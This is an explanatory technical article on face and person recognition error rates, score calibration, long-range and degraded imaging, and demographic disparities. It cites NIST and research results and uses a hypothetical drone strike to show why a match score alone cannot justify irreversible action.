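# Face and person recognition before irreversible action: error rates, calibration and abstention

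## How a recognition system arrives at a name

Face recognition automatically identifies a person from an image of the face. It unlocks phones, checks travellers against their passports and searches police photo collections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use it every day. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system about fifty years ago; it located landmarks such as the corner of the mouth and compared their positions. Deep neural networks became the dominant method in the mid-2010s. They learn to tell faces apart by training on very large collections of photographs. Related systems recognise people by their build or gait (the way they walk), and the steps below apply to them with little change.

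Most mistakes by a recognition system do little harm. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, for example, the owner enters a code instead. In an invented example with higher stakes, a drone films a man crossing a yard. Software compares his face with a watchlist, here a stored set of images of 500 wanted people, and gives the closest comparison a score of 4.5. The operators have chosen 4.0 as the lowest score that counts as a match, so a name appears on their screen, and they have a few minutes to decide whether to fire. Killing is the main case of an irreversible action, one whose harm to a wrongly identified person nobody can undo or adequately compensate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, included drone video of this kind in its latest evaluation of face recognition in video (Hom, Grother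 and Ngan, 2025, *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*).

### From image to score

The software first finds a face in the picture, crops it and turns it to a standard position. In video, it also tracks the face from frame to frame and may select the frames in which the face is easiest to recognise. The new image or clip of the person in question is called the probe.

A neural network then converts the face into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, the network is trained on pairs of photographs. Training adjusts its parameters, typically tens of millions of them, to make embeddings of the same person more similar and embeddings of different people less similar. The result is a general way of describing faces, which also works for people who were not in the training data. Adding somebody to a watchlist therefore takes one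 usable photograph and no retraining.

Next comes the comparison. The stored images of known people form the gallery (a watchlist is a gallery of wanted people), and the software has already computed an embedding for each of them. A common measure of likeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them,

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Many products rescale this number or use another formula. Whatever the formula, the output is a similarity score, and the system reports a match when the score is at or above a chosen threshold.

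Hom and colleagues give a toy example of how video can produce conflicting results for one person. A clip shows one woman, Marcia, who is in the gallery. The tracker loses her twice, so the software treats the clip as three appearances and runs three searches. In two of them the closest gallery entry is another woman, Mary, with scores of 3.142 and 2.901. In the other, Marcia comes first with 4.498. With a threshold of 4.0 the system reports only Marcia, and NIST counts the clip as a success because one correct hit is enough. NIST applies the same rule to errors, so a person who is not in the gallery counts as a false positive if any one search reaches the threshold. A longer clip therefore gives the system more chances to report both right and wrong names.

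### Two tasks, four error rates

Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether two images show the same person, as a passport gate does. Open-set identification, or one-to-many search, takes one image, the probe, and looks for that person in a gallery that may not contain them. The drone's task is open-set identification. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that this is harder because, when the person is absent, the algorithm has to assign a low score to every entry in the gallery.

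Each task can go wrong in two ways. The table defines the four error rates, using invented counts for one algorithm at two thresholds with a gallery of 1,000 people.

| Rate | What the tester runs | Errors at threshold 3.0 | Errors at threshold 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | 1,000,000 pairs of images of different people | 100 pairs reach the threshold: 0.01% | 10 pairs: 0.001% |
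| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 10,000 pairs of images of the same person | 50 pairs fall below it: 0.5% | 200 pairs: 2% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | 10,000 searches for people absent from the gallery | 952 searches return somebody: 9.5% | 100 searches: 1% |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | 10,000 searches for people in the gallery | 50 searches fail to return them: 0.5% | 200 searches: 2% |

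The FMR and the FPIR in the table describe the same algorithm at the same settings, yet the FPIR is about a thousand times larger. If a search consists of N independent comparisons, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

which is close to N × FMR as long as the result is small. NIST works through a case with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and 20,000 gallery entries. The FPIR comes to 0.18, so nearly one search in five for an absent person returns a stranger's name.

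The formula fails for some products. Some algorithms adjust each score based on all the others in the gallery, and some search an index instead of making every comparison. A few of these keep the FPIR roughly level as the gallery grows. NIST advises testing one-to-many search separately rather than inferring its errors from one-to-one results.

Algorithms can easily distinguish a young woman from an old man, so testing on random pairs of people gives a misleadingly low false match rate (FMR). NIST says the two people in each pair should be of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

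### What moving the threshold does

Marcia's clip shows the trade-off. A threshold of 3.0 would make Mary's score of 3.142 a match and put a false name on the screen, while a threshold of 4.5 would make the system miss Marcia, who scored 4.498. Over many searches with a given algorithm and set of images, raising the threshold lowers the FPIR but raises the FNIR, and lowering it does the reverse.

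Grother, one of the scientists behind NIST's tests, says in the talk *Face Recognition* (2026) that the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, such as meeting a security target or limiting how many candidates go to human reviewers. For the drone's operators, a higher threshold means the system fails to identify more of the wanted men who cross the yard, while a lower one means it misidentifies more bystanders as wanted men.

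Police searches have traditionally used no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of faces, say the eight most similar, for a person to examine. If the man in the photograph is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong, so the FPIR is 100% by design. The list is a set of leads, and treating its first entry as an identification in a strike decision would be a misuse of it.

When a search returns nothing, a user may be able to lower a strict threshold without removing it. Grother describes a hypothetical search, in the style of the company Clearview AI, that returns no candidates at a threshold of 45. If the user lowers the threshold to 42, two candidates appear, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The user is now accepting weaker matches on the same evidence.

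NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, algorithms often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish the match from a false one. Algorithms have improved considerably since then, so the percentage is out of date, but the distinction between ranking first and scoring high still holds.

### Why 0.95 does not mean 95% sure

NIST says that a score cannot be understood as a probability, even if it lies between 0 and 1. Developers choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and often change them between versions of the same product.

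Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. A 2025 algorithm by the company Paravision gave a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high with it. A 2014 algorithm by NEC gave a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match the photographs, because about one in 500 pairs of different people reach that score with it. Another 2014 algorithm gave 2,521, a score that nearly half of all pairs of different people reach.

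A score of 0.95 therefore cannot be interpreted until someone has measured how often pairs of different people score that high with that algorithm on that kind of image. Suppose one pair in 1,000 does. Against a watchlist of 500, the formula above gives an FPIR of 39%, so about four in ten people who are not on the list would still be matched to a name with a score of 0.95 or more. An operator who read that score as "95% sure" would be badly wrong each time. The probability that a particular match is correct also depends on how likely the person was to be on the list before the score was known, so it has to be calculated separately.

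### Who he is and whether he may be attacked

The algorithm returns a pointer to a stored image. The name comes from the record someone attached to that image, so if the record is wrong, the name can be wrong even when the face comparison is correct. In searches of 12 million police mugshots, Grother finds some very high similarity scores between images filed as different people. Some of these pairs are twins or siblings, and the rest are labelling errors, where one person appears under two identities.

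Even if the system has correctly identified someone as X, the operators still need a status claim, which is that X may lawfully be acted against, for instance as a combatant. No measurement of a face bears on that claim. The law decides which facts do, and the camera supplies almost none of them. NIST's examples of watchlists include counter-terrorism lists and lists of compulsive gamblers, and the same software would match the same face equally well against either. A place on the list records an earlier judgement about what X did or what role X held. That judgement may have been mistaken, or it may be out of date, since a man who has left an armed group or surrendered has the same face as before.

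If the identity claim is 99% probable, and the status claim is 90% probable given that the man is X, the chance that both are true is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. Better face recognition can raise only the first probability. If the identity claim is false, X's file is irrelevant, and the operators know almost nothing about the man in the yard.

None of the four error rates measures whether the people on the list belong there. An algorithm with an FPIR and an FNIR of zero would still correctly match a person who should never have been on the list.

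### How accurate the best systems are on good photographs

NIST tests developers' algorithms on images they never see and updates the results through the year. Its standard setting for one-to-one comparison is an FMR of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in one recent update, an Iris ID algorithm had an FNMR of 1.08% at that setting on pairs of border-crossing photographs. It placed 112th among more than 350 algorithms. NIST rates border photographs as medium quality, with flaws in pose, cropping and exposure. The leading algorithms therefore miss fewer than about 1% of true pairs on ordinary official photographs, while accepting roughly one false pair in a million.

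For one-to-many search, ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported an FNIR of 0.15% for NEC, then among the leaders. Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026) reported that the gaps between developers had narrowed in the August 2026 results. By September, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American newcomer, had risen sharply in the one-to-many rankings, according to Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' report interprets NIST's evaluations as showing about one error in 1,000 attempts, depending on conditions, but elsewhere gives the top systems one error in several hundred attempts under ideal conditions. A fair baseline for misses is between 0.1% and 1%, and a more exact figure would mean little without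 the name of the algorithm and the type of photograph.

The owner largely chooses the baseline false positive rate. If an FMR of one in a million held for the people in front of the drone, a watchlist of 500 would return a name for about one stranger in 2,000. That rate may well not hold, even with good photographs. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the September one-to-one results still differed between demographic groups.

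Grother's own summary, from June 2026, is that a face search succeeds 100% of the time under five conditions:

- the algorithm is recent and among the leaders
- the person is in the gallery
- the gallery photograph is not too old
- nobody has manipulated the image
- the image has only limited quality problems

He adds caveats for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences. The requirement that the person be in the gallery matters most for the drone. Because of it, the 100% measures only how often the system finds wanted people, not how often it would name a passer-by.

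Within those limits, recognition can work well even with difficult photographs. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. Photographs of him in shadow, with his head pitched by 55 degrees and in full profile returned the portrait in first place with a high score. A few others gave poorer results, including one for which the portrait did not appear among the first 50 candidates. The demonstration used only one man's face and does not show how often false positives occur.

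Age limits accuracy even when the photographs are good. Grother reports that Clearview AI's February 2024 algorithm, searching a gallery of 1.6 million travellers, missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males whose gallery photographs had been taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. The algorithm was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Accuracy is therefore well below the baseline when a watchlist relies on an old school photograph.

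Video can come close to the baseline in a favourable setting. Hom and colleagues compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on footage from a self-boarding gate, where one webcam filmed 250 actors at a chokepoint. With a gallery of 48,000 and a threshold that allowed one false positive, the best miss rate fell from 9% to zero.

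## How distance, angle, low light and smoke change the error rates

People at a boarding gate pass a fixed camera at close range, which makes them easy to recognise. A drone may film a man from hundreds of metres away, from above, at dusk or through smoke. Any of these conditions can stop the software from finding his face, turning it to a standard position or computing an embedding close to that of his gallery photograph. The software returns no name if it can't find a face, but if it computes a poor embedding, it may return either no name or the wrong one.

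Finding the face can be hard even in ordinary video. NIST's report on a first round of tests in 2015, *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, notes that a scene may contain no faces or many, at different sizes. The second round, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, added outdoor footage from 300 metres or more and from elevated platforms.

### Video from ordinary cameras

In the second round, Hom and colleagues ran 31 algorithms from 11 developers. They presented the results in April 2025, ahead of a full report planned for later that year. The table compares each round's best algorithm on the same footage, excluding the boarding gate.

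| Footage | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage area, 2 webcams | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena, 11 consumer cameras | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse, 10 professional cameras | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space, professional and older cameras | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

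Each row shows a large gain, but the rows are not comparable because the galleries, the amount of footage and the number of false positives allowed differ. Video journalism remained the hardest. Hom and colleagues explain that celebrities in such footage often appear in profile, and that their gallery photographs, like the footage, are uncontrolled. They also stress that results depended heavily on the algorithm, so a buyer cannot assume that every product will match the best figure.

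### Range

With the same lens and sensor, a face twice as far away covers half as many pixels in each direction. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, Gorgon Stare, a US surveillance system carried by an MQ-9 drone. It combined 368 cameras to watch an area ten kilometres square, with each pixel covering about 15 centimetres on the ground. A face is roughly that wide, so it would fill about one pixel. Operators could still follow a person, but no software could recognise the face.

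A longer lens captures a distant face in more pixels. In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) recorded the faces of 70 volunteers with phones, filmed the same people outdoors from 100 metres, and compared the two sets of images using four face recognition networks. With optical zoom, a face measured about 210 by 250 pixels, and the networks rejected only 0.4% to 2.5% of same-person pairs.

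Without zoom, a face measured 18 by 22 pixels, with the eyes four pixels apart. At that size, the best networks accepted only about 80% of same-person pairs from ground level, even after combining 40 video frames and using ten reference images of each person. The threshold was lenient, set to give a false match rate of 1% on another dataset. NIST's standard setting for one-to-one comparison is 10,000 times stricter.

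The networks did little better than chance from the third floor of a building, again without zoom. Their equal error rates, where the FMR equals the FNMR, were between 36.7% and 43.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The camera's height can explain little of this, since a camera nine or ten metres up looks down at only about five degrees from 100 metres away. Komaty and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of resolution, though they also used different cameras at the two positions. A range in metres is therefore hard to interpret without the lens, the sensor and the size of the face in pixels.

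A network that does well on clear photographs may not do well on tiny faces. The largest of the four networks was the most accurate with zoom, but the smallest did better than the largest without zoom.

### Air turbulence

Zooming in cannot remove the distortion caused by air between the camera and the face. Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend light by different amounts, as above a hot road, so parts of the face shift and blur separately, in ways that change from frame to frame.

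Hom and colleagues tested recognition at long range with cooperative subjects, a long lens and a gallery of 48,000 people, at a threshold that gave a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%. Recognition was still possible at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. People who do not know that a drone is filming them would be harder to recognise than these subjects.

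Older work suggests that face detection fails first at the longest ranges. *Multi-Modal Human Authentication Using Silhouettes, Gait and RGB* (2022) reports satisfactory recognition at 300 and 650 metres with software that corrected for turbulence, but poor face detection limited the results at 1,000 metres.

*Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?* (2024) reports an earlier test in which a baseline system, at an FMR of one in 1,000, accepted 44.5% of same-person pairs in the nearest of four distance groups and 13.5% in the farthest. The footage came from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a US intelligence research programme. People cannot reliably judge by eye which frames will fail, because many BRIAR frames look poor but remain recognisable to modern networks, according to *TransFIRA+* (2026).

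### Steep and profile views

In an image taken from above, a person's hair, forehead or hat can hide their eyes and mouth. A profile image shows only half of the face. The gallery photograph is usually frontal, so either angle leaves the software with fewer features to compare.

Recognition software must first find the person, which is harder in aerial images. Nguyen and colleagues report that two leading object detectors lost 30% and 50% of their accuracy on aerial images compared with ground-level ones. Part of that loss comes from the tiny size of people in aerial images, not from the angle. The software must then use the eyes, nose and mouth to turn the face to a standard position, which is harder when a steep view hides some of them.

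The 20% miss rate for video journalism is the clearest measured sign that profile views still cause errors, although poor gallery photographs contributed to it. Simulated profiles had a milder effect in *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used an image generator to turn faces left or right. The accuracy of most networks fell by only about three percentage points. Edited portraits remain sharp and well lit, so the experiment leaves out much of what makes real footage difficult.

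### Low light and thermal cameras

A camera receives less light at night, so the picture becomes grainy with random noise, and a longer exposure blurs anyone who moves. The noise seems to harm recognition more than the change in brightness does.

Kang and colleagues altered standard photographs in 20 ways, each at five levels of severity, and submitted them to commercial services from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent. When they changed only the brightness, the services rejected at most 2% of the images, and accuracy on the rest stayed above 96%. When they added shot noise, which appears when a camera collects too little light, the services rejected between 63% and 94% of the images, often because they found no face. The noise therefore mainly impaired detection, but it also impaired comparison, with accuracy on the accepted images between 88% and 97%.

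Thermal cameras detect the heat a face gives off, so they work in darkness. However, the watchlist usually contains ordinary photographs, and a face looks quite different in a thermal image. Because the software has to match two different kinds of image, miss rates from daylight video do not apply.

Public data for measuring infrared recognition errors at long range are limited. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* lists earlier collections, including one from 2012 of 16 people in short-wave infrared at 400 metres and one from 2023 of 250 people in visible light and long-wave infrared at 500 metres. The BRIAR team has made its own infrared recordings but is holding them back for future research. *AttriBE* (2026) uses recordings of 251 people in visible light and three infrared bands, but it studies which personal attributes body-recognition networks encode, not how often a thermal system misidentifies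 people.

### Smoke and haze

Smoke blocks part of the light from the face and scatters other light into the camera. Narayanan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth*, give the standard model for each point *x* in the picture:

I(x) = t(x) J(x) + (1 − t(x)) A.

Here *J* is the clear picture, *A* is the surrounding light, *t* is the share of light that gets through and *I* is what the camera records. If *t* is 0.1, the difference between a dark eyebrow and pale skin shrinks to a tenth. Real smoke is uneven, so it can hide one part of a face more than another.

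There is very little evidence on recognising people through smoke. Narayanan and colleagues tested vehicle detection in real military smoke, and Kang and colleagues tested faces in simulated fog, so neither experiment shows how often a system can identify a person through real smoke.

For the first of these, A2I2-Haze, the US Army released fog oil over a test site while lasers measured how much light passed through, which ranged from 100% to less than 1%. A drone filmed from heights of 15 to 50 metres, and a ground robot filmed from inside the smoke. The scene contained vehicles, barriers and mannequins, but no faces to identify.

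Narayanan and colleagues scored four vehicle detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On the drone's images, the scores ranged from 50 to 69 out of 100. Haze-removal software raised one detector's score from 55 to 73, but some haze-removal methods lowered another's. One detector repeatedly mistook small test boards for vehicles. The paper gives no clear-air scores for comparison, so it does not show how much the smoke reduced accuracy. Telling two faces apart also requires far finer detail than finding a vehicle.

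A thermal camera may not solve the problem, because some military smoke also blocks infrared. The Army's generators can release graphite to block it, although this experiment used only fog oil.

In the fog simulation, Kang and colleagues found that commercial services differed widely in how often they rejected an image:

| Service | Images rejected in fog | Accuracy on accepted images in fog | Accuracy on clear images |
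|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 44.3% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| iFLYTEK | 7.4% | 92.2% | 98.0% |
| Tencent | 17.1% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

For Aliyun and Tencent, rejections account for most of the lost performance. Kang and colleagues also tested 19 open-source networks, whose accuracy in fog ranged from 84% to 93%. Those networks had an easier task, because the researchers had located and aligned the faces before adding the fog. All these figures come from one-to-one comparisons of 6,000 pairs of photographs, and searching a watchlist through fog would be harder.

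### Covered faces

Sunglasses, a scarf or a raised hand hides part of the face, and the software may fail to detect the rest. When Kang and colleagues covered random parts of the photographs, the three services rejected 30% to 40% of them. Accuracy on the remaining photographs ranged from 87% to 99%.

Accuracy can fall further when poor conditions combine. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) tested ArcFace, a 2019 network, on line-ups of six computer-generated faces. Each line-up contained the right person and the five others who looked most like that person. ArcFace chose correctly in 95.6% of them. Dark glasses or masks lowered this to 91.4%, and head rotations of more than 30 degrees lowered it to 93.8%. Low light alone made no real difference. All three conditions together lowered accuracy to 88.4%, a slightly larger drop than the separate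 drops added together.

The software always had to choose someone, so every error was a misidentification. A system that could decline to answer might have turned some of those errors into misses.

### Face, gait and body from long range

BRIAR has produced the most extensive public tests of these conditions combined. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, runs it. According to *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset*, the programme's first four collections cover 1,760 people, filmed from up to 1,000 metres away and at viewing angles up to 50 degrees. Volunteers walked, carried backpacks, stacked boxes and pretended to use a phone while ground cameras, rooftop cameras and drones filmed them. Most people in the third and fourth collections described themselves as white, which limits what the data can show about other groups.

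In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) tested their system, FarSight, on BRIAR. FarSight computes separate embeddings for face, gait and body shape, then combines the scores, giving less weight to the face when the image is poor. The main test used difficult footage of 424 people, taken from long distances or elevated positions, including drones. That is enough people to compare systems but too few to establish very low false positive rates.

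The table shows the share of listed people that FarSight missed at an FPIR of 1%. A "usable face" means the face is visible and the head is at least 20 pixels high. In the remaining footage, the face was hidden, too small or otherwise unusable.

| Evidence used | Missed, usable face | Missed, no usable face | Right person in top 20, usable face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 57.1% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
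| Gait | 75.9% | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Body shape | 83.1% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| All three | 44.9% | 69.3% | 95.5% |

Combining the three clearly helped. The field is also improving, since the previous version of FarSight missed 79.2% of listed people with a usable face and 91.1% without one. The newer system still missed nearly half and more than two-thirds, respectively, and one search in 100 for somebody absent from the gallery returned a name.

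The top-20 column looks far better because the right person only has to be among the 20 closest candidates. Gait alone achieved this in 93.2% of searches, but it missed 75.9% of listed people when the score had to pass the threshold.

Recognizing people by gait or body shape also requires suitable recordings in the gallery. FarSight's gallery included thousands of video tracks as well as photographs. A watchlist made from identity photographs contains no gait data for comparison.

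Gait results also depend on the training footage. The FarSight team trained its gait network partly on BRIAR video of people who were not in the test. Komaty and colleagues tested four existing gait networks, without retraining them, on their own long-range footage with a gallery of at most 70 people. Across changes in walking direction, the best network ranked the right person first in only 29% of searches when people walked normally, and in fewer when they carried a bag or wore a different jacket.

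### Why FarSight missed 32% in NIST's test

NIST's own evaluation of FarSight found a miss rate of 32%, again at an FPIR of 1%. Liu and colleagues report that two commercial systems, Azumane-2 and Sugawara-2, missed 53% and 66%. The system from STR, another team in the BRIAR programme, missed 54%. FarSight may have outperformed the commercial products partly because it was trained on BRIAR footage, but STR also contributed footage to that training collection, and its system did no better than the best commercial product.

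The gap between 32% and 44.9% comes largely from the use of different galleries. Liu and colleagues used BRIAR's "Simple" gallery in their own test, which holds about 884 people in each of two versions. NIST used the "Blended" gallery, with about 559 in each. Liu and colleagues found that the Blended gallery often gives better results because it contains sharp, closely cropped portraits resembling mugshots, although BRIAR's designers meant it to be harder.

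NIST's test could also use a slightly lower threshold because its gallery was smaller, and a lower threshold reduces misses. If comparisons are independent, an FPIR of 1% allows one false match in about 56,000 comparisons when the gallery has 559 people, but only one in about 88,000 when it has 884.

The two tests probably also used different evidence, since Hom and colleagues list body and gait recognition as outside the scope of NIST's evaluation. If FarSight relied on the face alone in that evaluation, the closest figure from its developers' test is 57.1%, not 44.9%, and the easier gallery made an even bigger difference. Liu and colleagues describe that gallery as having one frontal photograph per person, while Hom and colleagues describe a varying mix of photographs and video.

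The drone's operators depend on the quality of the watchlist as well as the drone's video. Neither percentage would apply if the watchlist photographs were blurred or outdated.

### When image restoration helps

Restoration software tries to remove blur, noise or turbulence before recognition. Several frames of the same face can supply real information, because turbulence distorts each one differently. The software also relies on patterns learned from other faces, such as their usual symmetry and the position of their features. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restore What Matters*, explain that these patterns may be wrong for the person in the picture. The restored face can look sharper but resemble that person less. In one of their examples, the image looked clearly better, but its similarity to the correct gallery entry fell.

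On BRIAR video, using the face alone, restoring every clip gave a miss rate of 51.6% at an FPIR of 1%. It is unclear whether restoration helped, because the reported miss rates without it differ. Liu and colleagues report 52.4%, as do Guo and colleagues in their text, but Guo and colleagues' results table lists 51.2%. Either way, restoration changed the miss rate by less than one percentage point.

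Guo and colleagues reduced the miss rate to 49.9% with a more selective method. They added a classifier that skipped restoration for about 70% of the footage that was already clear, and they trained the restoration software to preserve the features that the recognition network uses. When they trained the software for recognition alone, without also requiring a faithful picture, it badly damaged the images and the miss rate rose to 52.5%.

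Training a recognition network on poor images can help more than restoring the images it is later tested on. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues added low-quality BRIAR images to a network's training data, and the share of searches with the right person in the top 20 rose from 65.1% to 73.9%. Restoring the test images as well added only another 0.6 percentage points.

These experiments measure misses at fixed false positive rates. They do not measure how often an invented feature would make a stranger match somebody at a threshold chosen in advance, so a sharper picture is not extra evidence of who the man is.

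### Misses and false matches

When the threshold is strict, poor images mainly cause misses. Komaty and colleagues filmed volunteers walking from 100 metres away to within about 3 metres of the camera. Scores for the same person rose steadily as the volunteers approached, but at the far end they overlapped heavily with scores for different people. With a stricter threshold, the volunteers had to come closer before the networks recognised them.

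The tests provide much less information about false matches. NIST and the FarSight team report misses at an FPIR of 1%, adjusting the threshold until the false positive rate reaches that level, so any damage from poor images appears as extra misses. An operator who chose a threshold using clear photographs might get more or fewer false positives on blurred video, and could find out which only by testing on similar video.

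Wrong answers can become more common among the images that a system accepts. In Kang and colleagues' fog test, Tencent's error rate on accepted images rose from 0.3% to 2.4%, and iFLYTEK's from 2.0% to 7.9%. These errors include misses and false matches. Aliyun, which rejected the most images, had the smallest increase. A service that rejects poor images can thus avoid some errors, but it answers less often.

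A higher miss rate also makes the remaining alerts less reliable, even if the FPIR stays at 1%. Suppose a system scans equal numbers of listed and unlisted people. With a miss rate of 1%, it produces 99 correct alerts for every false one. With FarSight's miss rate of 69.3%, it produces about 31. Real streets contain far more unlisted people than listed ones, so the actual ratio would be much worse.

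Lowering the threshold to recover the missed people would not make the worst footage usable. In the third-floor test by Komaty and colleagues, even the best network had an equal error rate of 36.7%. At the threshold that gives this rate, it would miss more than a third of the listed men in one-to-one comparisons and wrongly match strangers equally often. Over 500 independent comparisons, practically every stranger would match somebody on the drone's watchlist.

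## How error rates differ between groups of people

NIST finds that false match rates vary greatly with region of birth, sex and age, even in good photographs. Missed match rates vary much less and depend largely on image quality. When a match can lead to lethal force, false matches matter more to a bystander, who could be killed in someone else's place.

### Why the two errors behave differently

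A missed match occurs when two images of the same person look too different. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's web page on group results, gives two examples of how photography can cause this. Poor lighting can under-expose a dark face, and strong lighting can over-expose a pale one. A camera that isn't adjusted for height also photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. Skin colour and height differ between groups, so careless photography produces unequal miss rates.

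A false match occurs when the embeddings of two different people are too similar. If a network's training data included few members of a group, the network may not have learned the features that distinguish them, so similarity scores between different people in that group rise. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a network trained on only one Black person, which would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual.

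Training data explain only part of the difference in error rates between groups. Some experiments with balanced data still produced unequal error rates, and some with less balanced data produced more equal ones. Balance is also hard to define. The BUPT-Balancedface dataset, for example, contains equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Asian and Indian faces appear larger in the pictures. Hairstyles and beards may also affect error rates. Developers rarely disclose what data they used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a commercial product's gap comes from the training data.

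### What NIST has measured since 2019

For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On good photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asians, which suggests that training data matter.

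In the same tests, miss rates depended on the quality of the photographs. In US mugshots, which police take with a standardised set-up, Black and white people had the lowest miss rates. In lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates than others.

Grother and colleagues also pointed out that much of the public debate about biased face recognition cited studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task.

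NIST's current one-to-one table, last updated in March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which the records do not contain. To measure false matches, NIST compares good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age band and region. Each algorithm has one threshold for everybody, which gives an overall false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000. To measure misses, NIST compares medium-quality airport photographs with good portraits.

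The Federation of American Scientists analysed this table in 2026. The top algorithm produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were about one in 50 and one in 15,000. Across the ten best algorithms, the average ratios were smaller:

| Comparison | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | about 23 |
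| Women to men | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | about 2.9 |

Other NIST figures support a gap of several hundred times between the extremes. NIST found that an algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 and one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, a ratio of about 220. The region that the figure of 23 refers to is less certain. NIST says the Africa column in its table compares East Africa with Eastern Europe, but the Federation of American Scientists attributes the figure to West Africans.

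NIST tests one-to-many search separately, by searching for about 858,000 visa-like photographs in a gallery of border photographs of about 350,000 people. Among women who were not in the gallery, one algorithm falsely matched East Asians about 200 times as often as Eastern Europeans, and West Africans about 19 times as often. With another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

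Those ratios partly reflect the makeup of the gallery, which held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. East Asian women therefore had more chances to match someone similar. After adjusting for group size, NIST estimated that the FMR for West African women was about 60 times that for Eastern European women with one algorithm, and about four times with another. Buyers can therefore narrow the gap considerably by choosing a different product.

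### One threshold, unequal risks

Most systems use a single fixed threshold because they cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. In slides from 2022, NIST set a threshold so that one in 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45 who were not in the database returned a name. At the same threshold, the rate for women of that age was nearly nine in 1,000.

According to Grother and colleagues, many academic studies hide differences in false positive rates between groups because they compare the groups' miss rates at equal false positive rates. A deployed system uses the same threshold for everyone, so its false positive rates differ between groups.

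In a one-to-many search, the risk also depends on who is in the gallery. NIST (2022) extends the formula for the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to a gallery of several groups:

FPIRᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ.

Here *i* is the group of the person searched for, *nⱼ* is the number of gallery entries from group *j*, and *FMRᵢⱼ* is the rate at which a person from group *i* falsely matches a person from group *j*. Strangers from the same group match far more often than strangers from different groups.

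In NIST's results for men aged 20 to 35, the Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched two different Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons and two different Ghanaian men about once in 1,550. It falsely matched a Polish man with a Ghanaian man at most about once in a million comparisons. The table applies the formula to watchlists of 500 men in this age group.

| Man searched for, not on the list | FPIR, 500 Polish men on list | FPIR, 500 Ghanaian men on list |
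|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2.1% | at most about 0.05% |
| Ghanaian | at most about 0.05% | 28% |

In this example, a search of a list of Polish men is less likely to wrongly return a match for a Ghanaian than for a Pole who isn't on the list. But if the list is of Ghanaians, more than one in four searches for a Ghanaian who isn't on it return a match. The threshold here is lenient, and a stricter one would lower the false match rates for both groups on both lists.

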